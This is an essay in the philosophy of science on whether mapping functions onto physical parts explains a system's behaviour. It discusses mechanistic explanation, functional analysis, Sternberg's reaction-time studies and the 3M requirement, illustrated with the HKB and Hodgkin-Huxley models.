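# Does mapping functions onto physical parts explain what a system does?

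## What does it mean to map functions onto parts?

Scientists often account for a complex system by dividing what it does into smaller tasks and assigning each task to a physical part. For example, the heart pumps blood because its four chambers contract and relax while its four valves keep the blood from flowing backwards. Similarly, a cell harvests energy from food in three stages. By the middle of the twentieth century, biologists had located one stage in the cytoplasm, the material that surrounds the cell's nucleus, and the other two in different regions of the mitochondrion, a small body within the cytoplasm. Some philosophers think such assignments explain how the system works. Others think that many of them only redescribe its behaviour in anatomical or engineering terms, or that the list of tasks would explain just as much without naming any parts.

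Biologists seldom explain things by deriving them from laws of nature, which is what philosophers of science took explanation to mean for much of the twentieth century. In *Explanation* (2005), Bechtel and Abrahamsen searched for journal articles with both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis" in the title and found 302; a similar search with "law" found none. They belong to the new mechanism, a movement that took shape around 2000 and puts parts and their organisation at the centre of explanation in the life sciences. Philosophers, including the movement's critics, now take most of their vocabulary for discussing mappings from it.

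### Phenomena, parts and functions

When someone fills a drip coffee maker with cold water, puts ground coffee in its paper filter and presses the switch, it makes hot coffee in a few minutes. This is the phenomenon, the behaviour or capacity of a whole system that someone wants to explain. It has to be identified first because it determines what belongs to the mechanism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) points out. The rubber feet under the coffee maker do nothing for the brewing, but they are relevant, and the filter is not, for someone who wants to know why the machine stays put on a wet worktop.

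A part is a physical component of the system, though philosophers have had trouble saying anything more exact. Stuart Glennan, one of the early new mechanists, proposed in 1996 that it should be possible in principle to remove a part and study its properties elsewhere. The jug and the filter pass that test easily. Some components of living things fail it because they become unstable outside their surroundings, and Glennan later required only that parts be stable enough to count as objects. Most ways of dividing a system are also useless for explaining it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen borrow Carl Craver's example of dicing a system into small cubes, none of which would do anything that helps to explain the whole. Like Craver, they reserve the term "working parts" for components whose operations give rise to the behaviour of the whole.

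The function of a part is what it contributes to a capacity of the system that contains it. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed this definition in 1975. It makes functions relative to the capacity in question, and it doesn't require that anybody designed the part to do its job. A mechanism consists of parts whose activities and organisation together produce or make up a phenomenon. Organisation matters as well as the parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a heap of sand, whose mass is the sum of its grains' masses however they are arranged, with a mantle clock, whose parts are not interchangeable and have to fit together in space and time. If someone fits the coffee maker's one-way valve backwards, the machine has the same parts but won't brew coffee.

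A mapping assigns the functions, variables or states in an account of a system to the system's physical parts or states. For example, "the filter holds back the grounds" assigns one function to one part.

### Decomposition and localisation

In *Discovering Complexity*, a 1993 book on how life scientists arrive at models of mechanisms, Bechtel and Richardson describe two strategies researchers use to map functions onto parts. Decomposition separates the system into components, and localisation assigns particular functions to particular structures.

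A functional decomposition starts with a system's overall behaviour and breaks it into simpler operations that would together produce it. We can do this for the coffee maker without opening it: something must store the water, heat it, lift it to the top of the machine, spread it over the grounds, hold the grounds back and keep the finished coffee warm. A structural decomposition starts with the object and breaks it into physical parts. A common inexpensive coffee maker has a tank, a one-way valve, a metal tube with an electric heating element fixed along it, a hose running upwards, a spray head, a filter basket and a hot plate for the jug.

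Localisation then matches the functions to the parts. The tank stores the water, the spray head spreads it, and the filter holds back the grounds. Lifting is harder to assign because the machine has no pump. Instead, the element boils some of the water in the tube, the bubbles push hot water up the hose, and the valve stops it from escaping back into the tank. Lifting therefore belongs to the element, valve, tube and hose together. The element heats the water, helps lift it and warms the hot plate, so it serves three of the functions on the list. The list also looks slightly wrong now, since heating and lifting turn out to be a single process that the functional decomposition had split in two.

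Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe that researchers in different fields usually propose the functional and structural decompositions separately, and that both often change repeatedly before they fit each other. For example, the cell biologist George Palade described the folded inner membrane of the mitochondrion in 1952, several years before anyone recognised what the folds were for.

A successful match is also evidence that the part and the operation are both real. In 1949 Palade and Albert Claude argued that the Golgi apparatus, which microscopists had seen in cells since the nineteenth century, was an artefact of how samples were prepared. They had good evidence, since they could produce similar-looking structures from materials much like the stains. Serious doubts about the structure ended after Palade found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell packs them for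 secretion. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that a failure to link operations with parts can be grounds for doubting one or the other. Such a failure does not always justify doubting the operation, though. Someone who searched the coffee maker for a pump and found none would be wrong to conclude that nothing lifts the water, because a function need not have a part of its own.

Researchers can seldom settle a localisation just by looking at the parts, so they intervene, which means changing one variable or part to see what else changes. If they remove the coffee maker's valve, the water still heats up but much of it bubbles back into the tank. This is good evidence that the valve contributes to lifting the water and not to heating it. Ideally, the intervention has no side effects. Otherwise the experimenter can't tell whether the missing part or a side effect made the difference.

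This method suits a coffee maker unusually well. According to *Machine-Likeness and Explanation by Decomposition*, it works only for systems with a certain causal orderliness, which machines have and living systems may lack. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, go further and argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localisation. If they are right, some behaviour has an explanation but no mapping of the kind just described.

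### Describing, predicting and explaining

Craver and Kaplan (2011), in *Towards a mechanistic philosophy of neuroscience*, use the heat gauge on a car's dashboard to distinguish prediction from explanation. A driver who watches the needle climb can describe the engine's state accurately and predict that it is about to overheat. But the reading does not explain why the engine is overheating, since a coolant leak, a broken fan and a jammed thermostat would all move the needle the same way.

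Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), points to Ptolemy's model of the heavens. Astronomers could use it to predict where a planet would appear in the night sky, but its system of circles upon circles does not explain why planets move. Similarly, Snell's law gives the angle at which a beam of light bends on entering glass, and a student can apply it perfectly without knowing why light bends.

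Someone might insist that Ptolemy's model did explain the motions of the planets, and Craver admits that more examples won't refute this. He defends his view on practical grounds instead. Borrowing from the philosopher James Woodward, he measures an explanation by how many "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions it enables people to answer. A chart of brewing times for different amounts of water lets someone answer a few such questions about a coffee maker. Someone who understands the element, the tube and the valve can answer those and others, including what will happen when the chart no longer holds because limescale has narrowed the tube or the valve has stuck open. But on this measure explanatory force comes in degrees, and the chart has a little of it, whereas the heat gauge example suggested a sharper line between what explains and what doesn't.

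Whether something explains also depends on what one is asking. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, illustrate this with the ideal gas law,

$$pV = nRT,$$

where $p$ is the pressure of a gas, $V$ its volume, $n$ the amount of it, $T$ its temperature and $R$ a constant. Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The law helps to explain the pop: with $n$ fixed and the pressure roughly steady, a higher $T$ means a larger $V$, and the rubber gave way. Now suppose someone asks why gases expand when heated. The law is no help at all, because it is just a more precise statement of the fact that they do. An answer would have to bring in the molecules.

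The question about the balloon calls for a causal (or "etiological") explanation, which cites what led up to an event. The question about gases calls for a constitutive explanation, which cites the parts and organisation that make a system capable of what it does. Both kinds apply to the same object. There is coffee in the jug because somebody pressed the switch, and the machine can make coffee because of its element, valve and tube. When scientists map functions onto parts, they nearly always want a constitutive explanation, and redescription is a danger in explanations of this kind. Siegel and Craver compare the old joke that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power of causing sleep, with the more scientific-sounding claim that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, encodes memories because it has the function by which memories are encoded.

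Craver worries about words such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which he calls filler terms. They are harmless as placeholders for work still to be done, but researchers who forget that a term is a placeholder have only an illusion of understanding.

### Marr's levels

Much of the debate relies on a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982 for studying anything that processes information. Marr distinguished three levels of analysis, using a cash register as one of his examples. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because, for instance, the order in which a customer hands over the goods should not affect the bill. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps it takes to get from one to the other. The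 register might hold prices as decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying where necessary. The implementational level concerns the physical realisation, in cogs or in transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register, which is why Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected. Mappings of functions onto parts mostly run between the algorithmic and implementational levels. How much a lower level matters to a higher-level explanation is still disputed. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Marr insisted that the computational level is independent of implementation, while the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds the opposite view. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to the systems behind chatbots, with the prediction of the next word or word fragment as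 the computational problem and networks of artificial neurons as the implementation.

### The question

If someone picks out a phenomenon, divides it into functions and assigns each function to a part, have they explained why the system behaves as it does?

A mapping may give only locations. Knowing that the heating happens in the base of a coffee maker helps anyone who has to repair it, but doesn't explain how the water gets to the top. A mapping may also restate the behaviour in new terms, as when someone attributes the brewing to a "brewing unit". Or it may explain the behaviour by describing how the parts interact to produce coffee. We often can't tell which of these a mapping does from the wording alone. "The hippocampus encodes memories" could identify where damage disrupts memory, restate the fact that people remember things, or summarise a detailed account of cells and connections.

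In neuroscience, the answer determines which models count as explanations. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains nothing if its elements have no plausible counterparts in a mechanism. In research on artificial neural networks, the answer bears on whether an account that fits a network's behaviour also correctly describes how the network works. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that neurons and other obvious components often fail to map cleanly onto meaningful roles. The answer also matters to theorists of consciousness, because they disagree about whether experience depends on functions alone or also on what performs them. Because of this disagreement, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in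 AI, splits Marr's implementational level into a system's intrinsic causal structure, its functions as a living organism and its coupling to an environment.

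## Can an account of functions explain without naming parts?

A recipe divides baking a cake into steps such as weighing, mixing and heating. The cook as a whole does each step, and the recipe names no part of the cook. Psychologists often explain mental abilities in much the same way, by setting out what a person must be able to do and in what order. Robert Cummins, the philosopher whose definition of a function appeared earlier, argues that such accounts can be good explanations. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver think these accounts are unfinished descriptions of mechanisms.

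### Functional analysis

When Cummins began writing about functions, philosophers of science such as Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel assumed that stating an item's function explains why the item is there. On this view, vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate blood. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) pointed out that an artificial pump also circulates blood, so nobody can deduce from the circulation that an animal has a heart. Even if the deduction worked, it would explain nothing. A surveyor can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow is not why the building is that tall. Functions explain the presence of things that somebody deliberately put in place, such as the pointer of a sundial. In natural systems, an item's function helps explain the behaviour of the system that contains it, as the heart's pumping helps explain the circulation.

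A functional analysis explains a capacity of a whole system. Cummins (2000), in *"How Does It Work?" vs. "What Are the Laws?"*, treats capacities as dispositions, like salt's disposition to dissolve in water. The analyst breaks a capacity down into "less problematic" capacities and specifies a program, by which Cummins means any organisation that a flow chart could represent. The system exercises the original capacity by exercising the simpler ones as the program specifies.

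Cummins argues that dividing a capacity into simpler ones need not match dividing the system into parts. The two divisions largely match on an assembly line, where each simple task belongs to a worker or a machine at some point along the line, and they mostly match in the coffee maker. But someone who works out 27 × 32 on paper has to multiply 2 by 7, add 5 and 1, and so on. These are capacities of the person, and so far as anyone knows, no component of the brain has the capacity to multiply 2 by 7.

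Cummins's 1983 book, *The Nature of Psychological Explanation*, contains an example that Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, retells. A person who has looked at a bright light sees an afterimage on a wall, and the afterimage seems to shrink as the person walks towards the wall. Cummins analyses this disposition into simpler ones: to tell whether an object is present, to determine the size of its image on the retina and its distance, and to compute its apparent size from these. Roughly, the computation is

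$$S = \theta D,$$

where $S$ is the apparent size, $\theta$ the size of the retinal image and $D$ the distance. When someone halves the distance to a real object, $\theta$ doubles and $S$ stays the same. An afterimage is a fixed patch on the retina, so $\theta$ can't change, and halving $D$ halves $S$. The analysis also tells us what would happen if the person backed away (the afterimage would seem to grow). It leaves open which parts of the brain do any of this.

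Cummins gives three measures of how much an analysis explains. It explains more when the simpler capacities are far less sophisticated than the original, when they differ from it in kind, and when the program connecting them is complex. The measures tend to rise together, since simple steps need more organisation to produce a sophisticated result. The sleeping pill's "dormitive virtue" fails on all three, since it only restates the original capacity and has no program. In *Pseudo-mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, Hommel (2019) complains of a similar problem, that most "explanations" in these fields merely classify a phenomenon under a broader category.

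A program made of simple steps might still not be the one the system uses. Cummins therefore asks for evidence, independent of the analysis, that the system has the simpler capacities. If we explain how a child divides by citing the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and subtract, we should be able to show separately that the child has these abilities. He also says that an analysis must eventually end in capacities that we can explain by looking at the system itself. Otherwise we have no reason to think that we have analysed the capacity as this system has it. This concedes a lot to people who want explanations to name parts, but it requires parts only at the bottom of the analysis, not one for each function along the way.

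### The mechanism sketch argument

In 2011 Piccinini and Craver argued that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, a description of a mechanism that leaves out some of its parts or their properties. Once somebody fills in what is missing, the analysis becomes a full mechanistic explanation. Suppose a psychologist explains how people recognise faces by positing, among other things, a store of faces they have already seen. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, a paper about the argument, suggests that one might complete this explanation by adding that some part of the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, stores those faces.

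Piccinini and Craver's reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.
2. A simpler capacity is a genuine part of the explanation, and not an arbitrary slice of the original capacity, only if specific components or configurations of components exercise it.
3. Someone who gives up this requirement can no longer tell an analysis that explains from one that merely predicts the same behaviour.
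4. Merely predicting behaviour does not explain it.
5. So anyone who offers a functional analysis as an explanation makes a commitment about components, whether or not they name any.
6. Mechanistic explanations describe both what components do and their structure. An account that gives only what they do is an incomplete mechanistic explanation.
7. So functional analyses that explain are mechanism sketches, and psychological explanation is a kind of mechanistic explanation.

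Cummins accepts that prediction is not explanation. The dispute is over whether each simpler capacity must belong to components, and over whether anything else could separate a true analysis from a false one that makes the same predictions. (Kaplan and Craver's 3M requirement, from the same year, makes a similar demand of models in general.)

How hard it is to meet the requirement in step 2 depends on what counts as "configurations of components". When a person multiplies 2 by 7, some configuration of neurons is surely involved, even if it is scattered across the brain and different each time. The requirement is very easy to meet if such a configuration counts. But if the configuration must be more definite, Cummins's multiplication example may fail the requirement, although it looks like a perfectly good explanation of how someone gets to 864.

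*The Distinctness Question* raises two objections of its own. The first is that analysing recipe-following into steps such as reading and recognising ingredients ascribes every capacity to the whole person, whereas a mechanistic explanation ascribes capacities to parts. The paper concludes that these are different types of explanation even if some component does lie behind each step, and it restricts the sketch thesis to the box-and-arrow diagrams in which psychologists divide a system into functional components. The second is that Piccinini and Craver have shown, at most, how psychologists *ought* to explain things. Whether psychologists who draw a box intend to refer to a structure in the brain is a question of fact, which an argument about good explanation can't answer. Stinson, another critic, offers evidence that might help, having found cases in research on attention and memory in which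 psychologists had not replaced their functional terms with neural ones over time.

This second objection counts against the claim that psychology and neuroscience are the same practice, but not against the claim that an analysis without parts fails to explain. To assess the latter claim, we need to know whether psychologists can pick out the right analysis in some other way.

### What reaction times can show

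Cummins describes two machines that multiply. One uses the method of partial products taught in school. The other uses repeated addition, so it computes 24 × 7 by adding twenty-four sevens. The machines give the same answers, but a person can tell which is which by timing them, without opening either. The adding machine takes about twice as long to compute 24 × 7 as 12 × 7. The partial-products machine takes about the same time for both, because its time depends on how many digits the multiplier has.

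Someone could build a machine that multiplies by partial products but delays its answers to imitate repeated addition. Cummins admits that the imitation might be hard, but not impossible, to detect. An experimenter might disable the delay without disabling the multiplication, or give the machine numbers so large that computing the delay itself takes too long.

The philosopher Barrett used this example against Piccinini and Craver in 2014. He argued that side effects such as timing can give psychologists adequate reason to accept one analysis over another, even when they know nothing about the neurology. Barrett grants that a functional analysis implies that some parts or other carry out the functions. But if mechanists require no more than this, he says, everyone is a mechanist and the sketch thesis is no longer interesting.

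Psychologists have used timing in this way. In experiments published in 1966 and 1969, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits and, after a pause, a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been on the list and another if it had not. They made very few mistakes, so Sternberg assumed that they had the whole list in memory, and he was interested in how long they took to respond.

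Suppose that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time. Let $c$ be the time for one comparison, $n$ the length of the list, and $b$ the time for everything else, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever. If the test digit was not on the list, they have to go through all of it, and the response takes

$$T_{\text{absent}} = b + cn.$$

If the test digit was on the list, the prediction depends on what they do when they find it. People who stop at a match will find it, on average, about halfway through:

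$$T_{\text{present}} = b + c\,\frac{n+1}{2}.$$

As the list gets longer, response times should then rise half as steeply for present digits as for absent ones. People who always continue to the end of the list will take $b + cn$ in both cases, so their response times should rise equally steeply.

Sternberg found that the slopes were the same, with each extra digit on the list adding about 38 milliseconds whether or not the test digit was there. If people stopped at a match, then with a list of six they would make 3.5 comparisons on average instead of six when the digit was present, and answer about 95 milliseconds sooner. They didn't, so Sternberg concluded that people search exhaustively, checking every digit even after finding a match. The participants were unaware of doing this.

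Shapiro (2017), in *Mechanism or Bust?*, offers an explanation that names no parts. A participant took no longer to respond to a digit that was absent from a list than to one that was on it, because the participant checked the whole list either way. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, spells out why this explanation seems complete. Learning which cells did the checking would tell us something new about the participant, but it would not improve the explanation of the response times.

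However, Sternberg's reaction times rule out a simple search that stops at a match, but not every rival to exhaustive search. In the early 1970s the psychologist James Townsend showed that a system can produce the same straight, parallel lines by comparing the test digit with all the remembered digits at once, if it works more slowly the more digits there are. Piccinini and Craver worry about this situation, in which different analyses predict the same behaviour. But neuroscience may not be the only way to decide between the analyses, since psychologists may find another behavioural test for which they predict different results.

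A commenter on *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post in which Piccinini announced the argument, mentions Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Their analysis predicted people's behaviour with about 90 per cent accuracy. The commenter thinks this would be a striking accident if the analysis got nothing right about how people solve the puzzles, though he grants that it explains only the subtasks, their order and the result.

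### Models whose elements are not parts

Following Craver, Weiskopf judges a model in two ways, by how much evidence supports it and by how accurately and in how much detail it represents its target. He thinks a purely functional model can improve in both respects. For example, a psychologist who says that people can rotate mental images might add that they do so in steps of two degrees, or five, and then look for evidence of the step size. The model becomes more detailed and better confirmed without naming any physical parts.

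Many models in psychology have components, but Weiskopf denies that these have to match components of the brain. His main example is a model of how people recognise objects, which John Hummel and Irving Biederman published in 1992. The first of its seven layers represents an object as a line drawing. Later layers find the corners, axes and filled regions, identify the simple solids (blocks, cones, cylinders) that make up the object, and represent how these fit together. The last layer classifies the object. Like people, the model recognises objects well when they change size or appear in mirror image, but less well when the picture is rotated.

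Weiskopf thinks that we may well not find separate areas of the visual cortex that match the model's layers, and that this would refute the model only if its layers were supposed to be places. He just requires that some stable pattern of organisation in the brain carry out the processes in the right causal order. If this is correct, "sketch" is the wrong word for the model, because psychologists who add detail to a model of this kind add more functions and never arrive at a description of cells and regions.

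Weiskopf also uses Craver's own standards against him. Craver says that the real parts of a mechanism have stable properties, can be detected in several independent ways, can be manipulated, and exist under normal conditions. Some models of how people sort things into categories contain "attentional gates", which determine how much a feature such as colour or shape counts. The brain need not contain a gate. But psychologists can detect the effect of attention in people's judgements of similarity and in how they sort things, and can change it by offering rewards or introducing distractions. So attentional gates seem to meet all four conditions.

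Another of Weiskopf's examples helps him less. Hummel and Biederman's model contains links that make distant cells fire together and that work, for practical purposes, infinitely fast. No connection in the brain can do that, as Hummel and Biederman themselves say. Weiskopf replies that *something* in the brain does what the links do. That may be so, but the model doesn't explain how distant cells come to fire together. It seems better to say that the model explains recognition, given that they do.

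In a later blog post, *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, Weiskopf restated his view and wrote that location matters in mechanistic models, whereas the boxes in a psychological model could be anywhere. Piccinini replied in the comments that leaving out location, like leaving out any other detail, just makes a model sketchier. He and Craver had already allowed that components need not be easy to localise. Weiskopf objected that this makes the mechanist's thesis nearly trivial, because it began as a substantial claim about systems with localised parts. One commenter wondered whether both sides were now describing the same things and disagreeing only about whether to call them mechanistic components. The commenter seems largely right about what a component is, since both sides require something that scientists can detect robustly.

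Another commenter objected that modellers can't know in advance that location in the brain is irrelevant. In a well-known 1993 experiment, the psychologist Dare Baldwin put two unfamiliar objects in separate buckets. An experimenter looked into one bucket and said "modi", and young children later tended to pick that bucket's object as the modi. Psychologists took this to show that children read a speaker's intentions. In 2011 Samuelson and colleagues varied the experiment and found that the result depended on whether an object kept a consistent place. They reproduced the results with a model whose elements form spatial maps, much as some areas of the cortex do. Weiskopf accepts that facts about the brain's layout can help show whether a psychological model is correct, but he denies that they must therefore be part of the model's explanation.

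### Multiple realisation

An older argument for leaving parts out relies on multiple realisation, the fact that different physical structures can perform the same function. A paper filter and a steel mesh, for example, both hold back coffee grounds. Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that different physical structures can also realise the same psychological state, and critics of the sketch argument, including Weiskopf, draw on this idea. If creatures with different brains search their memories in the same way, an explanation that cites the search applies to all of them, whereas one that cites particular cells applies only to some.

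Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 with the example of jade. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike and are both tough. If a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade and all of them happen to be jadeite, the results give little reason to expect the same of nephrite, which has different causal powers. Kim concluded that we can't safely extend generalisations about a function from one kind of realiser to another. If so, a generalisation about memory search is implicitly about one kind of brain.

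Kim's example shows only that some generalisations fail to carry over. "It tears when wet" is true of paper filters but not steel ones, but "It keeps out grounds that are larger than its holes" is true of both, because it follows from what makes something a filter. Researchers have to establish case by case whether psychological generalisations are more like the second example. Parts can also be more stable than functions. Neuroscientists have found that one brain region often contributes to many functions. Rumana points out that this is compatible with multiple realisation, since functions may be stable with respect to some phenomena and parts with respect to others.

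### Which question is someone asking?

Rumana thinks Piccinini and Craver's argument works for only some questions. She concedes that it fails for general ones, such as how people search short lists in memory. If the same functions recur in people whose brains differ, we have good reason to describe the functions alone.

She also concedes the point for contrastive questions about a single event, which ask why one thing happened rather than another. Saying that Socrates's drink contained poison is enough to explain why he died rather than lived. Shapiro uses Sternberg to address a question of this kind, namely why a response took a certain time rather than longer.

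A non-contrastive question asks about the whole event. An explanation of Socrates's death therefore has to include everything that made a difference to it, and an explanation of a participant pulling a lever has to include the cells and muscles involved as well as the search. Rumana argues that nobody answering such a question has a reason to cite functions and leave out parts. Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation then represent the same kind of dependency, which she takes to be enough to make them the same kind of explanation.

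Scientists hardly ever try to list everything that made a difference to one event, such as a pull of a lever. Piccinini and Craver also said that they were concerned exclusively with explanations of capacities, which are not single events. Rumana therefore defends a similar argument more than the one they gave. Her argument also doesn't show that functional analyses are the incomplete member of the pair, a claim she sets aside.

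Rumana thinks even this restricted argument may fail because of the tasks that people perform in experiments. Sternberg's participants nearly always pulled the *correct* lever. A full record of their neurons and muscles would include which lever moved, but Sternberg's instructions and the numbers on the list made one lever correct. Rumana describes a chain in which ink marks form digits, the digits stand for numbers, the test number is or is not on the list, one of two statements is therefore true, and so one lever is correct. The participant goes through a matching series of steps: encoding the marks, representing the numbers, identifying whether the test number was on the list, reaching a verdict and pulling a lever. On her view, a functional analysis explains how people answer correctly by showing how the steps in the two chains correspond.

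Lining up two chains of five steps is easy in itself. Mathematicians call a mapping $f$ a homomorphism if it preserves operations, so that

$$f(x \bullet y) = f(x) * f(y),$$

where $\bullet$ is an operation in one structure and $*$ the corresponding operation in the other. Rumana notes that this is a weak condition, which the two chains meet just by having five steps each. She therefore adds that each step in the participant must "register" the matching step in the task. Psychologists usually leave this relation unexplained, and "register" looks much like the filler terms that Craver complains about. Rumana suggests that a component registers a feature of the task when it satisfies, on behalf of the whole mechanism, a constraint that this feature imposes.

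Whether all this separates functional analysis from mechanistic explanation depends on what a task is. Some philosophers would say that a task is just what a mechanism does, or what natural selection favoured it for doing. In that case the task adds nothing to the mechanism, and Rumana's version of the sketch argument stands. But if what counts as correct depends on things such as numbers and truths, independently of any mechanism, a functional analysis represents something that a mechanistic explanation leaves out. Rumana favours this second view but defends only the conditional claim, knowing that many philosophers of science are reluctant to believe in abstract objects. In a companion paper, Rumana argues that fully explaining why people succeed at a task more often than chance would predict requires both the mechanism and its fit to the task.

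## Does a model explain only if its elements map onto a mechanism?

Psychologists often explain with boxes and arrows, while neuroscientists often use equations. An equation can accurately predict what a person's hands or a nerve cell will do without representing anything inside the person or the cell. In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed that such models explain only if their elements map onto a mechanism.

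### The 3M requirement

Kaplan and Craver set out the condition in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. The name "3M" comes from "model-to-mechanism mapping", and the requirement has two clauses. In a successful explanatory model:

(a) the variables correspond to things in the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon, namely its components, their activities and properties, and the way they are organised;

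(b) the dependencies between those variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations between the mechanism's components.

For example, a model of the coffee maker might have one variable for the temperature of the heating element and another for the flow of water up the hose. These variables meet clause (a), and the model meets clause (b) if its equation links them because boiling drives the flow. The chart of brewing times fails because neither the amount of water nor the brewing time is a part of the machine or something a part does.

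Kaplan and Craver base the requirement on the difference between predicting and explaining. A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm without explaining it. They think only what produces a phenomenon explains it, so a model that represents none of the causes inside a system can describe or predict what the system does but can't explain it. They also challenge their opponents to find another defensible sense of "explanation" in which such models explain.

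Nolen's *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation* (2013) finds the comparison between models and barometers strained, because scientists often fit a complex model to one set of data and then use it to predict another. If the predictions succeed, the model is less likely to fit by accident. But a barometer also predicts storms that weren't used to calibrate it, so predicting new data can't be enough to make a model explanatory.

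The requirement that a model's elements map onto a mechanism can be much weaker than it sounds. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, extended it to computational models of the brain. As Ross (2015) points out in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Kaplan asked only that at least one variable correspond to at least one identifiable part of the mechanism, and that at least one dependency between variables correspond to at least one causal dependency between parts. He added that models that meet this requirement explain better when they include more of the relevant detail about the mechanism.

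### Two fingers and a metronome

Kaplan and Craver's main example of a model that fails is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz (HKB) model. In experiments that Scott Kelso published in 1981, people moved both index fingers from side to side in time with a metronome. Some moved them in phase, pointing both fingers towards the middle and then both outwards. Others moved them in anti-phase, pointing both fingers left and then both right. When Kelso sped up the metronome past a critical rate, people who had started in anti-phase switched to moving in phase without meaning to.

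In 1985 Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with a single variable, the relative phase $\phi$, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is $0$ when the fingers move in phase and $\pi$ when they move in anti-phase. It changes over time according to

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive and the ratio $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up.

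At both $\phi = 0$ and $\phi = \pi$ the right-hand side is zero, so a person moving perfectly in either pattern will continue in it. But nobody moves perfectly, so we need to know what happens after a small disturbance $\delta$. Near anti-phase, $\phi = \pi + \delta$. For small $\delta$, $\sin(\pi + \delta) \approx -\delta$ and $\sin(2\pi + 2\delta) \approx 2\delta$, which gives

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx (a - 4b)\,\delta.$$

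The disturbance shrinks if $4b > a$ and grows if $4b < a$, so anti-phase movement becomes unstable when $b/a$ falls below $1/4$. The same calculation near in-phase movement gives $d\delta/dt \approx -(a + 4b)\,\delta$, so disturbances there shrink at every speed.

The model predicts that people who have switched will not switch back when the metronome slows down, because in-phase movement is still stable. It also predicts that people moving in anti-phase will recover from a disturbance more slowly as they approach the critical rate. If $a = 1$, a disturbance shrinks at a rate of 3 when $b = 1$ but only 0.2 when $b = 0.3$. According to Povich's *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, the model accurately predicts how long the relative phase takes to settle after a disturbance.

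However, $\phi$ describes the movement that we wanted to explain. Haken, Kelso and Bunz treated the fingers as two coupled oscillators, but no term in their equation represents a nerve, muscle or brain region that might couple them. The equation also doesn't explain why $b/a$ falls with speed, or why it reaches $1/4$ at a particular rate. The same equation fits two people who coordinate their limbs with each other, although no nerve connects them. Kaplan and Craver conclude that the model describes the behaviour compactly but does not explain it.

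### The same equation, before and after a mapping

A nerve cell fires when sodium ions rush in through channels in its membrane, raising the voltage, and potassium ions then flow out, lowering it again. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modelled this in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. They wrote the potassium current as

$$I_K = \bar{g}_K\, n^4\,(V - E_K),$$

where $V$ is the voltage across the membrane, $E_K$ the voltage at which the potassium current would stop, $\bar{g}_K$ the greatest possible conductance, and $n$ a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the recent voltage. They chose the fourth power because it fitted their measurements, and they warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for the mechanism they tentatively had in mind.

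Craver argued in 2006 that the original model was not a full mechanistic explanation, because terms such as "activation" stood in for parts that nobody had identified. Biologists later found that potassium channels have four subunits. If a channel opens only when all four are in the right position, and $n$ is the probability that any one of them is, then $n^4$ is the probability that the channel is open. Cao and Yamins (2021) report in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that all parties to the dispute consider the model clearly mechanistic once its variables map onto subunits of the channels.

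Scientists kept the same equation but could now say, with evidence, what its variables stood for. They could then use it to answer more questions, such as what happens if a drug blocks the potassium channels ($\bar{g}_K$ falls, so the voltage takes longer to return to rest). Someone might do the same for the HKB model by finding what $a$ and $b$ correspond to in the nervous system. Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, argues that scientists can "upgrade" dynamical models, which describe how a system changes over time, into mechanistic ones by adding commitments about the underlying mechanism.

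### Do counterfactuals make a model explanatory?

Defenders of dynamical models think many of these models explain as they are. Silberstein and Chemero wrote in 2008 that a model is good enough as an explanation if it accurately describes what scientists observe and predicts what would have happened in different circumstances. Mechanists also value answers to what-if questions, so they can't easily dismiss this standard. Nolen uses a model from epilepsy research to argue that dynamical models can meet every demand mechanists make of a good explanation.

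The HKB model has some explanatory force on Woodward's measure, which Craver adopts, because experimenters can use it to control the phenomenon. Speeding up the metronome makes people's fingers switch. A barometer doesn't offer this kind of control, since pushing its needle down doesn't cause a storm.

As with the ideal gas law, whether the HKB equation is explanatory depends on the question. It helps to explain why one person's fingers switched when the metronome sped up, but not why people have a critical rate at all. Kaplan and Craver are right about the second question, which asks for a constitutive explanation, but they go too far when they say the model explains nothing.

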